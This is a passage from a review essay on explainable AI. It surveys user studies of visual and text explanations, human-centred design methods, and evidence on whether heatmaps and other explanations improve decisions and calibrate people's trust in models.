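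People who used Transformer Explainer answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than the video group or the blog group. They did better than the video group on the overall structure of a transformer and better than the blog group on how settings such as temperature affect the output. Their results were weakest on the MLP layers, the only topic for which the tool had no interactive elements. This is consistent with interaction having helped, although the MLP layers may also be a harder topic.

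People who watched the videos rated their understanding about as highly as those who used the tool, but scored as low on the quiz as the blog group. A smooth explanation may have led them to overestimate how much they understood. Experimenting with a model gives people a chance to notice when their expectations are wrong, though the study did not test this directly.

The comparison also can't separate the effects of interaction and guidance. In an earlier test with 145 people, 74% preferred the tool to a blog, but some didn't know where to start. Cho and colleagues then added a step-by-step guide, and participants in the main study rated it the most useful feature. A version with the guide but no controls would show how much the controls add. The researchers also excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, mainly for signs of inattention. Exclusions after random assignment can make groups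 less comparable, for instance if one of the materials causes more of the weaker learners to lose interest.

Participants took the quiz right after the session, so it didn't measure how much they remembered a month later. It also covered only general concepts, so a high score wouldn't mean that someone could explain a particular chatbot answer.

Transformer Explainer has had more than 490,000 users in over 200 countries, and the video series has had over 7.5 million views. These figures show that many people want to understand how the models work, but not how many stayed long enough to learn something. The study doesn't show this either, because its participants were paid to take part.

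## Designing explanations for the people who read them

Cho and colleagues added a step-by-step guide to Transformer Explainer because people in an early test did not know where to start. In human-centred design, designers routinely look for such problems. They find out what readers want to know, pick an explanation method that can answer it, decide how to present the explanation, test whether readers understand it, and revise whatever readers misread.

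### Starting with the reader's questions

Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, match each of nine categories of questions to methods for answering them. The categories come from an earlier study, in which Liao and other colleagues interviewed 20 designers about what people ask of 16 machine-learning applications and sorted more than 50 questions.

Suppose a clinic uses a model to estimate patients' risk of developing diabetes in the next ten years. A doctor uses the estimate to decide whom to refer to a prevention programme, and the patient hears about it at an appointment. Together, the doctor and patient could ask questions from every category.

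| Category | A question in the clinic | Ways to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | What does the model generally go by? | Average importance of each feature, or a small decision tree that imitates the model |
| Why | Why is this patient's risk high? | SHAP, LIME, a rule, or similar patients with the same result |
| Why not | Why isn't it low, like her sister's? | The features that separate her from low-risk patients |
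| How to be that | What would bring my risk down? | Counterfactuals, the smallest changes that alter the result |
| How to still be this | How much weight could I gain and stay at low risk? | The range of values that leaves the result unchanged |
| What if | What if I gave up smoking? | Individual conditional expectation or partial dependence plots |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Accuracy, and the uncertainty of each estimate |
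| Data | Whom did it learn from? | A description of the training data |
| Output | What should I do with this number? | Guidance on what the estimate is for |

The last three categories are not about how the model reaches an answer, but people want to know about them too, and a short paragraph may explain them better than any chart.

A reader's questions also change over time. Liao and Varshney point out that a doctor needs an overview while learning to use a system, and the reasons for a particular estimate when treating a patient. Always showing both would crowd the screen, so designers can begin with a summary and let the doctor open the rest, an approach called progressive disclosure.

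Suppose a model estimates a 52-year-old woman's risk at 40%. Her doctor mainly wants to know why, and whether to believe the estimate. The screen could show the three largest SHAP contributions as bars, along with the estimate's uncertainty.

The patient wants to know what would lower her risk. SHAP doesn't show this, because it only divides up the current estimate. A counterfactual method can search for the smallest change that would bring the estimate below 30%. The designers have to limit the search to things she can change, because otherwise the result might be that she would need to be eight years younger. Even with this limit, the smallest change might be to stop taking blood-pressure tablets, if people who take them develop diabetes more often in the training data. Stopping would lower the estimate but could harm her, so a doctor should review the suggestions before she sees them.

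A patient probably needs a sentence or two instead of a chart. Liao and Varshney draw on Tim Miller's review of how people explain things to one another. People usually pick out a few causes and fit them to the listener, and they find causes more satisfying than statistics. The model can only support a statement about its own estimate, such as "the model's estimate would be 29% for someone like you who weighed 6 kg less". Because people prefer causes, designers may be tempted to write "losing 6 kg will cut your risk to 29%", which the model cannot support.

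The designers then ask patients what the sentence means. If four out of ten still take it as a promise, the designers reword it and try it on new people, since the first ten have already thought about the question. The doctor needs a different test, which should include patients for whom the model is wrong, because part of the doctor's job is to notice those errors. Liao and Varshney warn that a common laboratory test, in which people predict a model's output, can be a poor guide to how well an explanation works in practice. People may study an explanation more closely in an experiment than in a busy clinic, and someone who can predict the output may still not know when to doubt it.

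Starting with users' questions can miss things they don't think to ask about. A patient who assumes that the model used her whole medical record will not ask what was left out. Malin Eiband and colleagues proposed a method that could catch such assumptions. It compares what users believe about a system with what experts think users should understand, and the explanations then address the gaps. The question bank is also based on designers' accounts of what users ask, so a clinic would still need to talk to its own doctors and patients.

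### How often researchers follow the procedure

Few research projects go through all these steps. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu, 2024) reviewed 53 papers published between 2000 and May 2022 in the ACM Digital Library, a computer-science archive. About 85% of the papers involved people in evaluating a system, but only 28% studied users' needs or ways of thinking at the start, and 17% did both. Some of the papers that did both gathered requirements in the same study that tested the prototype, so the researchers could not check whether the prototype met those requirements.

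These figures make the field look better than it is, because Nguyen and colleagues included only papers with a user study. They found just one paper that evaluated the interface separately from the rest of the system. When researchers test the whole system at once and users do badly, it is unclear whether the model, the explanation method or the visualization is at fault.

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Ashley Suh and colleagues worked with a professional librarian to find 18,254 papers containing keywords related to explainability and interpretability. Of these, 253 also contained terms suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation, and 128 of those 253 included a human study, which is 0.7% of the total.

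The true share is probably higher. A keyword search can miss studies that use unexpected words, and some of the 18,254 papers may apply an explanation method without claiming that it helps anyone understand. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) found 146 papers with user studies, more than Suh and colleagues did, although it covered only work on interfaces and excluded low-ranked journals and conferences. But even if Suh and colleagues missed nine out of ten human studies, the share would rise only to about 7%.

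In the testing they reviewed, Cappuccio and colleagues counted 53 controlled experiments and 28 interview studies, but only four focus groups. They consider the rarity of co-design, in which users help create the design, a problem for the field. Researchers measured trust most often, in 33 papers, followed by understandability, in 30. Only 14 papers measured how well people performed a task, and 21 did not specify what kind of user the interface was for.

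Cappuccio and colleagues collected the design advice from these papers on a website called HERMES, where designers can filter it by field, type of user and type of model. They have not yet tested the site with designers.

### Seeing, reading and interpreting

A comprehension test can show that readers fail without showing why. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, propose a framework called CUE (Cognitive Understanding of Explanations), which separates three properties of a display:

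- **Legibility** is how easily a reader can make out the parts. A heatmap in pale yellow on white has poor legibility.
- **Readability** is how easily a reader can work out what the parts mean together. A decision tree with more than 20 nested branches may be perfectly sharp but hard to read.
- **Interpretability** is how well the display supports a conclusion about the model. The sentence "Model output reflects input patterns" is easy to see and read, but nobody can conclude anything from it.

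In the clinic, a colour-blind doctor might be unable to tell red bars from green ones, and new colours would help. They would not help a doctor who thinks that a long bar for blood sugar means a high reading, or one who reads the bars correctly but wrongly concludes that lowering blood sugar would cut the risk by that amount.

Labarta and colleagues tested the effect of legibility by changing the colours of heatmaps. They recruited 455 people online, of whom 78 reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness. Participants saw 16 photographs, each with a network's prediction and a heatmap made by LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME. The heatmaps used three colour scales: a standard blue-white-red scale, a softer version called Coolwarm, and Cividis, which is designed for people with colour-vision deficiency. Participants judged whether each prediction was correct and rated their confidence, their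 effort and the efficiency of the process.

Participants were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, although their average confidence was 73%. They appear to have accepted about 70% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. More than half had described their experience with XAI as intermediate or advanced.

The colour scale made no significant difference to accuracy, but people were so close to guessing that the test could hardly have detected one. With every colour scale, people with visual impairments reported less confidence, more effort and lower efficiency than other participants. Labarta and colleagues measured these gaps with a rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 if neither group tends to give better ratings and 1 if everyone without an impairment gives a better rating than everyone with one.

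| Colour scale | Gap in confidence | Gap in effort | Gap in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue–white–red | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The accessible scale had larger gaps than the standard one, the opposite of what Labarta and colleagues expected. They conclude that accessible colours are not enough to make an explanation accessible. They did not test whether the gaps differed between scales, so it is less certain that Cividis made things worse. The p-values for Cividis and Coolwarm are also much larger than such big gaps should produce with 455 people, which suggests that those two comparisons included fewer people.

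Labarta and colleagues also see the results as support for CUE, treating effort as a sign of legibility and confidence as a sign of readability. That reading seems generous, since the participants were confident about explanations that they evidently could not use. CUE is more convincing as a checklist for finding where a display fails.

### Letting readers adjust the picture

Interactive controls might help when a display contains too much to read at once. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, tested this with mock-up explanations for a model that identifies birds. They used heatmaps, bar charts of concepts such as "wing", and prototypes, which are image regions from the training photographs that the model treats as typical of a species. Each of these came in a static version and three interactive ones:

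- With filtering, a slider hid the less important parts of the explanation.
- With overlays, hovering over the explanation linked a place in the photograph to the name of the bird part there.
- With counterfactuals, users could edit the bird, for example by turning a red wing blue, and watch the prediction and the explanation change.

Twenty-four people with varying knowledge of birds and machine learning tried all 12 combinations. They significantly preferred overlays to both the static and the counterfactual versions, and found that overlays made it easiest to connect pixels with bird parts. Their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between versions.

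Counterfactuals overwhelmed half the participants, who could combine the options in six two-option menus to produce 64 possible birds. In 61 of 72 trials, people made one edit at a time and undid it before trying the next. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore suggest allowing only one edit at a time, which would reduce the 64 birds to seven. They also recommend a static starting view that people can understand without using any controls.

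Dropping the counterfactuals would be a mistake, though. Twenty participants found them useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general. The static concept chart had confused 16 people, and six worked out what it meant by editing the bird and watching the bars move. These results are promising, but the explanations were mock-ups, so the study could not test whether anyone had understood a real model. Panigrahi and colleagues also worry that people might keep editing until an explanation fits what they already believe.

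### Sketches in place of heatmaps

In the fox experiment, heatmaps probably failed because they showed people where to look but not what to look for. A drawing can show both. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that explains an image classifier's output with a few pen strokes. Its main example is a network that recognizes facial expressions.

The network first identifies facial movements, such as raised inner eyebrows, and then uses them to choose an expression. SketchXplain runs Grad-CAM to locate each movement, extracts fine lines from those areas of the photograph, and uses them to place its first strokes. It then adjusts the strokes about 1,000 times to reduce

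L = −cos(s, x) − 0.1 cos(s, y) + 0.01κ

where s, x and y are lists of numbers that CLIP, the network trained on images and text, produces for the sketch, the photograph and the predicted label. The cosine is higher when two lists are more alike, and κ measures how sharply the strokes bend. A low L therefore means a smooth sketch that resembles both the face and the label.

The second term makes the sketch easier to recognize, but it may also make it a less faithful explanation. Suppose the network has labelled a face "angry". One sketch has a similarity of 0.80 to the photograph and 0.20 to the word, and another has 0.79 and 0.35. If their strokes are equally smooth, L is −0.82 for the first and −0.825 for the second, so the program chooses the angrier sketch even though it looks less like the face. It would do so even if the label were wrong. The program drops the term for the last 30% of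 the adjustments to bring out finer details, but by then the label has influenced the drawing. Zhang and colleagues describe the sketches as rationalizations that go beyond the original network's reasoning.

The SketchXplain study tested how quickly people could read its sketches. Of 466 people recruited online, 176 passed a screening test and took part. In each of 72 trials, participants saw a picture for a fraction of a second and chose one of six expressions and up to three facial movements. The pictures were photographs, heatmaps, photographs with the unimportant areas masked, simple outlines, sketches from an earlier program called CLIPasso, and sketches from SketchXplain.

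When people had only 33 milliseconds to look, they matched the network's label more often with SketchXplain or an outline than with the photograph. With more time, they identified the expression best from the photograph. They also identified more of the relevant facial movements with SketchXplain than with any other display except the full photograph, and the fewest with heatmaps.

Participants saw the heatmaps without the photograph, which put heatmaps at a clear disadvantage. A heatmap alone is a blur with no face in it, and designers would seldom present one that way. The masked photograph is a fairer comparison, and SketchXplain still beat it on facial movements. But participants only had to recognize the expression in a picture, not predict the network's answers or notice its mistakes. A sketch drawn to resemble the label could make those mistakes harder to notice.

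In a smaller study, ten people without medical training used the displays to judge whether skin lesions might be melanoma. This time, Zhang and colleagues laid the heatmaps and drawings over the photographs. The soft edges of the heatmaps hid the border of the lesion, and a ragged border is a warning sign. The grey mask made one person think that the lesion varied in colour, another warning sign. Participants thought the sketches followed the lesion better, although one said the sketches took longer to understand than a plain outline.

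### Drawing a reader's conclusion back onto the chart

Other designers keep the original chart and help readers check their conclusions from it. *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with SHAP values from a model that predicts how a patient's diabetes will progress.

Users type what they think a chart shows. A language model sorts the statement into one of three types: reading a value, comparing features, or describing how a feature's attribution changes with its value. It then rewrites the statement in a form that users can check, with menus for anything they left out. The software fades the parts of the chart that are irrelevant to the statement and adds another type of chart if that would be clearer.

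In one example, a user sees a scatter plot of blood pressure against its SHAP values and writes, "Blood pressure contributes to increased diabetes progression in most patients". The software turns this into the numerical claim that more patients have a positive attribution for blood pressure than a negative one. It then draws the two groups side by side as swarms of dots. The negative group is larger, so the user was wrong.

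Nuthalapati and colleagues tested the tool online with 25 people. Only 44% said they could interpret the statements from the original charts alone, and 84% called the additions "very helpful". People who had missed an error in a statement spotted it 56% of the time after seeing the enhanced display.

The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of this was due to the new charts. People might have caught some of the errors by looking at the original chart again, or by writing down their conclusion, which one person said in a follow-up interview had made him think harder. It is also a concern that people still didn't catch 44% of the errors they had initially missed, because someone who has used a checking tool may be more confident in a wrong conclusion. Still, this approach addresses a problem that better default charts cannot solve, since no designer can foresee every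 conclusion a reader will draw.

### Adding text from a language model

Several of the lawyers who judged explanations of a refused loan wanted text beside the charts. Language models can now write such text for any chart. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested how readers respond to it. The 128 participants saw visualizations from seven decision scenarios, covering five explanation methods, with and without text. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the text from the image of the chart and some background information.

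With the text, ratings of understanding rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and ratings of trust by 0.26 points. The gain in understanding is equivalent to about one rating in three rising by a point. Both ratings improved in all seven scenarios, and people with the least experience of XAI benefited most. A smaller sample of 63 people, with text by the older GPT-4o, supported the results.

Truss and colleagues measured "perceived understanding" and "perceived trust". Readers rated their own understanding, which doesn't show whether they understood correctly. If the language model misread a chart and wrote that high blood pressure lowers the risk of diabetes, a reader could still find the sentence clear and give it the top rating. In the loan surveys by Kaufman and colleagues, people were poor judges of how well they had understood a chart.

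Beginners' ratings of an explanation may be an especially unreliable guide to how well they understood it. Liao and Varshney describe a study in which people new to AI gained less from explanations than experts did and were more likely to feel satisfied without good reason.

Higher trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it. Suppose readers rate their trust in a good model and a bad model at 3 points each, and the text raises both ratings to 3.26. Average trust has gone up, but readers are no better at telling the models apart. To make trust more appropriate, the text would have to raise trust in the good model and lower it in the bad one, and an average across scenarios cannot show whether it did. In the loan surveys, people who understood the charts better trusted the biased model less. Liao and Varshney mention an experiment with a nutrition recommender in which explanations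 with no useful content produced about as much trust as real ones.

Truss and colleagues found that perceived understanding partly mediated the gain in trust, which fits the idea that people trusted the model more because they felt they understood it. But the researchers did not manipulate understanding separately, so people who simply liked having the text might have rated both their trust and their understanding higher. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not measure people's mental models objectively.

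A stronger experiment would ask comprehension questions and include both reliable and faulty models. It could also plant errors in some of the texts and count how many readers noticed them. This matters because readers may rely on fluent text and stop checking the chart. The explanation would then be only as accurate as the language model's reading of the chart.

### Readers who cannot see the chart

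Generated text could also help people who are blind, because screen-reader software can read it aloud. Few other explanations are accessible to them. Cappuccio and colleagues counted 76 visual explanations in their review, compared with three that used sound and two that people could touch. *A Survey of Accessible Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), by Chukwunonso Henry Nwokoye and colleagues, found very little work on XAI for people with sight loss. The colour experiment by Labarta and colleagues does not fill this gap, since every task required participants to see a heatmap.

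Researchers have done more to make ordinary charts accessible. Ather Sharif and colleagues (2022) tested a tool, VoxLens, with 21 people who use screen readers. VoxLens gives a spoken summary of an online chart, plays the data as a series of tones, and responds to spoken requests for particular values. Compared with the usual ways of using online charts, it improved people's accuracy in extracting information by 122% and their interaction time by 36%. These charts did not explain AI models, but a similar tool should work for a bar chart of attributions, which has the same structure as any other bar chart. Users would still have to learn what an attribution means.

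The explanation is fairly easy to adapt for a blind patient because the chart only helps convey it. The clinic could give the three largest contributions in a sentence. Any generated text should come with a table of the numbers so that a blind reader can check it, as a sighted reader can by looking at the chart.

Heatmaps are harder to translate into words, because a list of pixel values would be useless. A person or a program has to name the highlighted parts. The overlays in the bird study labeled them for sighted people, and a screen reader could read the same labels aloud, along with how important each part was. SketchXplain identifies facial movements by name before it draws anything, so it could also report them in words.

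The difficulty is greatest when visualization has an enabling role. Nobody had set an algorithm to look for a watermark on the horse photographs, so a description written in advance would probably have left it out. To give blind analysts the same chance of discovery, designers would have to work with them to design tools for exploring the data by sound, touch or conversation.

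## Whether visual explanations improve decisions

A reader can understand an explanation and still make the wrong decision. To test whether visual explanations improve decisions, researchers give people cases with known answers and compare how often they are right when deciding alone, with a model's advice, and with the same advice plus a visual explanation. The difference between the first two conditions is the effect of the advice, and the difference between the last two is the added effect of the explanation.

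Studies that only compare people working alone with people who see both a model's prediction and a heatmap can mistake the prediction's benefit for the heatmap's. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the medical evidence, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Almost all of the six-point gain came from the prediction, and the 0.8 points added by the heatmap were not statistically significant.

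### Accuracy and appropriate reliance

Average accuracy can rise even when people get worse at catching the model's mistakes. Suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the model's advice is right in 80 of them. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Right answers | Alone | With advice | With advice and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model is right (80 cases) | 56 | 64 | 72 |
| When the model is wrong (20 cases) | 14 | 10 | 6 |
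| All 100 cases | 70 | 74 | 78 |

The heatmap raises accuracy from 74 to 78, but people now reject only 6 of the 20 wrong recommendations, down from 10. Accuracy rises only because people have become more willing to agree with the model, which is usually right. Someone who always followed the model would do better still, with 80 right answers.

In general, accuracy with advice is

pf + (1 − p)r

where p is the share of cases in which the advice is right, f is the share of right advice that people follow, and r is the share of wrong advice that they reject. In the example, the heatmap raises f by 0.1 and lowers r by 0.2, so it improves accuracy only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. If a hospital used the model on different patients and it was right only half the time, the same habits would produce 65 right answers with advice and 60 with the heatmap. People deciding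 alone would still get 70.

Researchers therefore need to include wrong advice and report f and r separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot study that used only correct diagnostic advice to keep the study reasonably short, and acknowledges this limitation. When all the advice is correct, any display that makes people agree with it more often will raise accuracy.

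### Heatmaps in a factory and on chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with people who inspect images for work. In both, a model gave every image a score from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 indicated a possible problem. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap. Every participant saw the model's score, so the experiments measured only what the heatmap added.

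In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, had 35 minutes to inspect 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects such as missing or wrong components. Everyone had a picture of a faultless board for comparison, and the heatmap marked places where the inspected board seemed to differ from a faultless one. In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which had at least one.

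| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items and the share of faultless items that a person classifies correctly, so someone who approved every item would score only 50%. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for the workers and 4.7 for the radiologists. Both gains were statistically significant, and the heatmaps did not slow either group down. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the model alone.

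With heatmaps, the factory workers followed more of the right advice and rejected more of the wrong advice, so their reliance became more appropriate. Senoner and colleagues give this as the main reason the heatmaps helped, but it does not apply to the radiologists, who rejected less of the wrong advice with a heatmap than without one. The radiologists found the same share of lesions either way, so their whole gain came from raising fewer false alarms. Judging from the figures, they correctly cleared about 77% of the lesion-free X-rays with heatmaps instead of 68%, or about four more out of 43. This is still useful because a false alarm can send a healthy patient for a CT scan.

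The percentages make the evidence on wrong advice look stronger than it is. The model's published accuracy implies that it made only five mistakes on the circuit boards and five on the X-rays. The difference between 86.4% and 96.9% therefore depends on how a few dozen workers handled five pictures, and the result might have been different with other pictures.

It is also unclear whether the workers learned anything about the model. Senoner and colleagues point out that the score was identical in both groups, so the heatmap gave no better prediction. But it did show workers where to look, which helps a lot when they have about ten seconds to search a crowded circuit board. A plain arrow might have worked as well. That need not concern a factory manager, but it matters if the experiment is cited as proof that understanding a model leads to better decisions.

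### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps protect people from being misled by a seriously flawed model. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

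Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with heatmaps beside them and 231 to see the predictions alone. Each clinician saw two cases without AI and then six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and the other three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over.

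Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far accuracy moved from that baseline, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss (the table's figures are rounded), which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have recovered none of the loss or more than half of it. Even at the upper limit, the clinicians would have done better without the model.

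The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes an X-ray with a heatmap showing that a biased model focused on bones outside the lungs, because bone density is a clue to age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the research team had expected participants to notice such heatmaps and stop relying on the model. The magazine also reports that the clinicians' accuracy fell mainly in specificity, meaning they diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

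### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. With the standard model, clinicians gained 1.5 points more with heatmaps than without, a smaller effect than in the factory but in the same direction. Heatmaps helped the factory workers reject wrong advice, but they did not help the clinicians or Senoner's radiologists do so.

Expertise might explain part of the difference. Radiologists routinely interpret X-rays, whereas Jabbour and colleagues recruited clinicians who treat patients and may know less about what a heatmap over an X-ray means. But expertise is not essential, since heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points when Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with online workers who had no factory experience.

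A more convincing explanation is that the factory workers could check the heatmap. If it marked a component, a worker could look at the same place on the picture of the faultless board and see whether anything was wrong. Clinicians could not check the biased model's heatmaps this way. An attentive clinician could tell from the highlighted bones that the model's prediction was made for a bad reason, but the prediction could still be right, since a patient of 85 may well have pneumonia. She would have had to realize that the bright bones were a warning and not a quirk of the software, and then make the diagnosis unaided.

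The models also made different kinds of mistakes. The factory model made a few scattered ones, while the biased models consistently followed a false rule. Someone who saw dozens of predictions might have noticed such a rule, but each clinician saw only three biased cases.

Senoner and colleagues suggest that the biased predictions made clinicians trust the AI less, which reduced the benefit of heatmaps with the standard model. This may be partly true, but the clinicians still trusted the biased models enough that their accuracy fell by 11 points.

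The studies differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. An experiment in the factory could help. Researchers could train a model on pictures in which every defective board lay on a green mat, so that the model learned to detect the mat. If workers saw heatmaps that highlighted the mat and still accepted the model's verdicts, this would suggest that even people who are good at checking a location have trouble recognizing a bad reason.

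### What the reviews and meta-analyses find

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each result was expressed as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

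Explanations made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues grouped all kinds of explanation together, so this finding is not specific to visual ones. They also compared results with and without explanations across different experiments, which gives weaker evidence than randomly assigning people within one experiment would.

Whether the person or the model was better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the model was better, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people classified 81% of bird photographs correctly and the model 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the model 73%, but together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging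 when to ignore the model.

The advice that researchers put less effort into studying explanations goes too far. Results varied enormously between experiments, and sampling error was estimated to account for almost none of this variation. An average effect near zero could combine benefits from heatmaps in a factory with harm from explanations elsewhere.

The choice of comparison also affects what a meta-analysis finds. Truss and colleagues cite one in which explanations significantly improved people's performance. Max Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help, but no better than people given AI advice without explanations.

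*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) offers the best evidence on visual explanations because it reviews only studies of saliency maps. Of the 68 user studies it covers, 47 compared showing people saliency maps with giving them no explanation. Of these, 55% found a benefit, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report several results. Müller warns against reading much into these counts because they ignore the size of the effects. Only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis, and fewer than one in ten tested experts in the subject of the images.

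Saliency maps usually helped people judge an image, as a radiologist does, only if the model was right. When people had to judge the model instead, for example by predicting its answers or finding its biases, the maps usually helped only if the model was wrong. Saliency maps therefore seem better suited to developers looking for faults than to doctors deciding whether to accept a diagnosis.

Several studies found that saliency maps made people agree with the model more without making them more accurate. In one, people became more likely to accept the model's low-confidence predictions and less likely to accept its high-confidence ones. In another, medical experts using saliency maps saw disease in normal images.

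*Beyond AI advice* (2026) suggests that it may be better not to show people a model's advice before they make their own judgment. It analyzes 16 conditions with explained advice, in which 1,423 people made 50,390 decisions, and compares them with a method that collects the person's and the model's judgments independently and then combines them. The independent method was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. For expert dermatologists, it raised accuracy by three points, while explained advice was no better than plain advice. It did worse than explained advice only on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51.1% of the time and so had little to contribute.

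There is less evidence on how visual explanations compare with other kinds. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a study of income predictions in which similar examples helped people when the model was right, while feature attributions tended to make them rely on it too much when it was wrong. The paper considers the evidence on feature attributions for tables insufficient. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 101 radiologists to see a bare diagnosis, a list of the five likeliest diagnoses or written reasoning. Truss and colleagues report that written reasoning has improved medical diagnoses compared with a model's standard output. Unlike a heatmap, written reasoning can mention a symptom or rule out a rival diagnosis, so its success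 is not evidence that heatmaps also improve decisions.

### Preferences and understanding without decisions

Many evaluations of new displays do not include a decision task. For example, *Designing effective explainable AI* (Maathuis, 2026) compared explanation formats for business loans and for suspected fraud in car insurance claims. Three underwriters and three insurance consultants judged up to five designs for each of four types of explanation: feature importance, counterfactuals, similar past cases and decision rules. They chose between two designs at a time and rated each design for qualities such as clarity and usefulness. Two AI consultants, a compliance officer and a developer then divided 100 imaginary dollars among the designs of each type.

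The underwriters and insurance consultants preferred short displays, such as a few decision rules or a plot of a case's risk beside similar cases. The other four often favoured more complete and technical ones. If a bank let its compliance officer choose the display, its underwriters might therefore dislike it.

The study had only six end-users, so one person's taste can change a ranking, and the two companies preferred different feature-importance designs. The study also cannot show which format leads to better loan decisions, because nobody decided a case with a known right answer. Seven experts who helped plan the designs had given "reduces over-reliance on AI outputs" a priority of 1.5 out of 2, higher than compactness, but clarity ratings cannot show whether any design met that requirement.

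A virtual-reality study included a task with right answers, though not a decision. For *Immersive Explainability*, de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people to watch a simulated robot drive towards a goal past five obstacles. After three seconds the robot stopped, and the participants ranked the obstacles by their importance to the robot. In half the scenes, each obstacle had a white outline whose thickness increased with the obstacle's effect on the robot's speed, according to a gradient attribution. Some scenes also showed the beams of the robot's distance sensor.

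The researchers compared each ranking with the order given by the attributions, using

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones. The average was 0.42 without outlines and 0.52 with them, a statistically significant improvement. Five obstacles make ten pairs, so people went from about 7.1 correctly ordered pairs to 7.6. This is a small gain for a display that contained the answer, perhaps because some outlines were too similar in thickness to tell apart. People also did quite well without the outlines, apparently by assuming that obstacles close to the robot or in its path mattered most.

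The correct answers came from the same attributions as the outlines, so the task measured how well people read the display. It would have given the same result even if the attributions had been unfaithful to the robot's neural network.

Participants felt they could perceive, understand and predict the robot better with outlines, sensor beams or both. Their average rating rose from 4.6 to about 5.5 out of 7. But neither display had a significant effect on the one question about trust calibration, which means trusting the robot as much as it deserves. With 24 people and a single question, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The question also relied on participants' opinions. Researchers could test behaviour by letting people stop the robot when they expect a collision, and counting how often they stop it unnecessarily or too late.

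### Wrong explanations beside right advice

A wrong explanation can do harm even when the advice is correct. Truss and colleagues describe studies in which an AI gave correct advice with wrong explanations. Participants inferred faulty reasoning from the explanations and kept using it after they stopped working with the AI.

Suppose someone is learning to tell huskies from wolves with the help of a classifier. It correctly labels a photograph "husky", but its heatmap highlights the snow. The learner accepts the right answer but also learns the false rule that snow means husky. A week later, without the classifier, she mistakes a wolf in the snow for a husky.

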